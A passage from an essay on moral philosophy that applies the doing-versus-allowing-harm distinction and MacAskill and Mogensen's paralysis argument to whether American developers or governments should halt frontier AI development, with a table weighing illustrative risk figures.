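A strict ban on causing harm therefore has the same fault as the rule. It forbids training AI, but it also forbids signing a treaty to stop, because negotiators, inspectors and laid-off engineers change the future as much as anyone. MacAskill and Mogensen consider this conclusion absurd and treat it as a reason to doubt the principles behind it.

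Defenders of the distinction have offered several answers:

- **Unforeseeable effects don't count.** MacAskill and Mogensen reply that any fixed probability below which people may ignore a harm would be the same for killing one person and killing a million, which is implausible.
- **Other people's choices break the chain.** The arms trader is their counterexample.
- **The chain is too tangled to count as doing harm.** They imagine pressing a button on a box full of unknown machinery, knowing that a person in the audience will die. Whoever presses it kills, however complicated the machinery.
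- **Benefits cancel the harms.** Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, restate the reply that doing good lacks the special weight that doing harm has.
- **The doctrine uses a narrower idea of causing.** *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a forum post, points out that nobody would say a schoolteacher caused a pupil's later child to be born, though the teaching may have affected it.

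The last answer is plausible, but it needs an account of which causes count. MacAskill and Mogensen instead prefer to act for the sake of the long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of an engineered pandemic. The expected benefits of such an act are on the same scale as its unforeseen harms. This doesn't help anyone choose between halting and continuing AI development, since both sides say they are protecting the long-term future.

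The argument is also less of a threat to a moderate prohibition on causing harm. Someone who accepts one can give extra weight to dangers that an agent can foresee and name, and treat the rest as cancelling out. The dangers of frontier AI are foreseeable, unlike the unforeseeable side effects of a trip to the shops, because the developers themselves describe them. Training a dangerous model can therefore still be wrong on this view, but the foreseeable harms of a ban also get extra weight if the ban counts as doing harm.

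### How much extra weight would change the answer

The illustrative figures for the two halts show how much the result depends on w, which now means how many times worse it is to impose a risk than to allow an equal one. Someone who thinks it wrong to run over one person to save five treats w as greater than 5, at least when the deaths are certain.

Suppose American developers choose the solo halt themselves. On the earlier figures, the halt lowers their own model's risk from 10 to 9 percent, but gives a rival that ignores their research a 30 percent chance of overtaking them with a model that carries a 15 percent risk.

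| | Risk from American models | Risk from rivals' models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10 points | 0 | 10 points |
| Solo halt | 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 points | 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 points | 10.8 points |

A solo halt raises the total risk by 0.8 points but moves much of it to someone else. If imposing a risk counts as w times as bad as allowing one, halting is better when 10w is greater than 6.3w + 4.5, which is true when w is above about 1.2. Treating imposed risks as even modestly worse than allowed ones would therefore make the solo halt the better option.

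The extra weight may count against the joint halt, because governments impose the halt. On the earlier figures, the halt removes 1.9 points of AI risk and adds 0.5 points from other developers and about 0.09 from delayed protection. If only the harm from delayed protection counts as imposed by the halt, halting remains better unless w is above about 16. If the danger from other developers counts too, that threshold falls to about 3.2. A government that sets w above 5 therefore has to decide whether it is responsible for what other developers do during the halt.

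Weighting the solo halt in this way faces a strong objection. American developers and a rival would endanger the same people, and each of those people could complain that the developers had raised their chance of death from 10 to 10.8 percent to avoid being the ones who caused it. Charlotte Unruh's answer to the paralysis argument, in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), supports this complaint. She argues that the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it when an act raises nobody's prior risk of harm. On these figures, continuing raises nobody's risk compared with the solo halt, so it gets no extra weight and the option with the lower total risk is better. The joint halt lowers the total by 1.3 points, so the ban gets no extra weight either, except for patients whom stronger AI would have saved during the halt.

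MacAskill and Mogensen think a policy can be wrong even if it lowers everyone's risk. Their example, taken from the philosopher Frances Kamm, is an ambulance whose computer prevents it from braking for a pedestrian when more people on board would die if it stopped. If everyone is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, buying the ambulance improves everyone's chance of survival, but they think it would still be wrong for the town to use it. People who agree with them, unlike people who would buy the ambulance, have a reason to favour the solo halt even though it raises the total risk.
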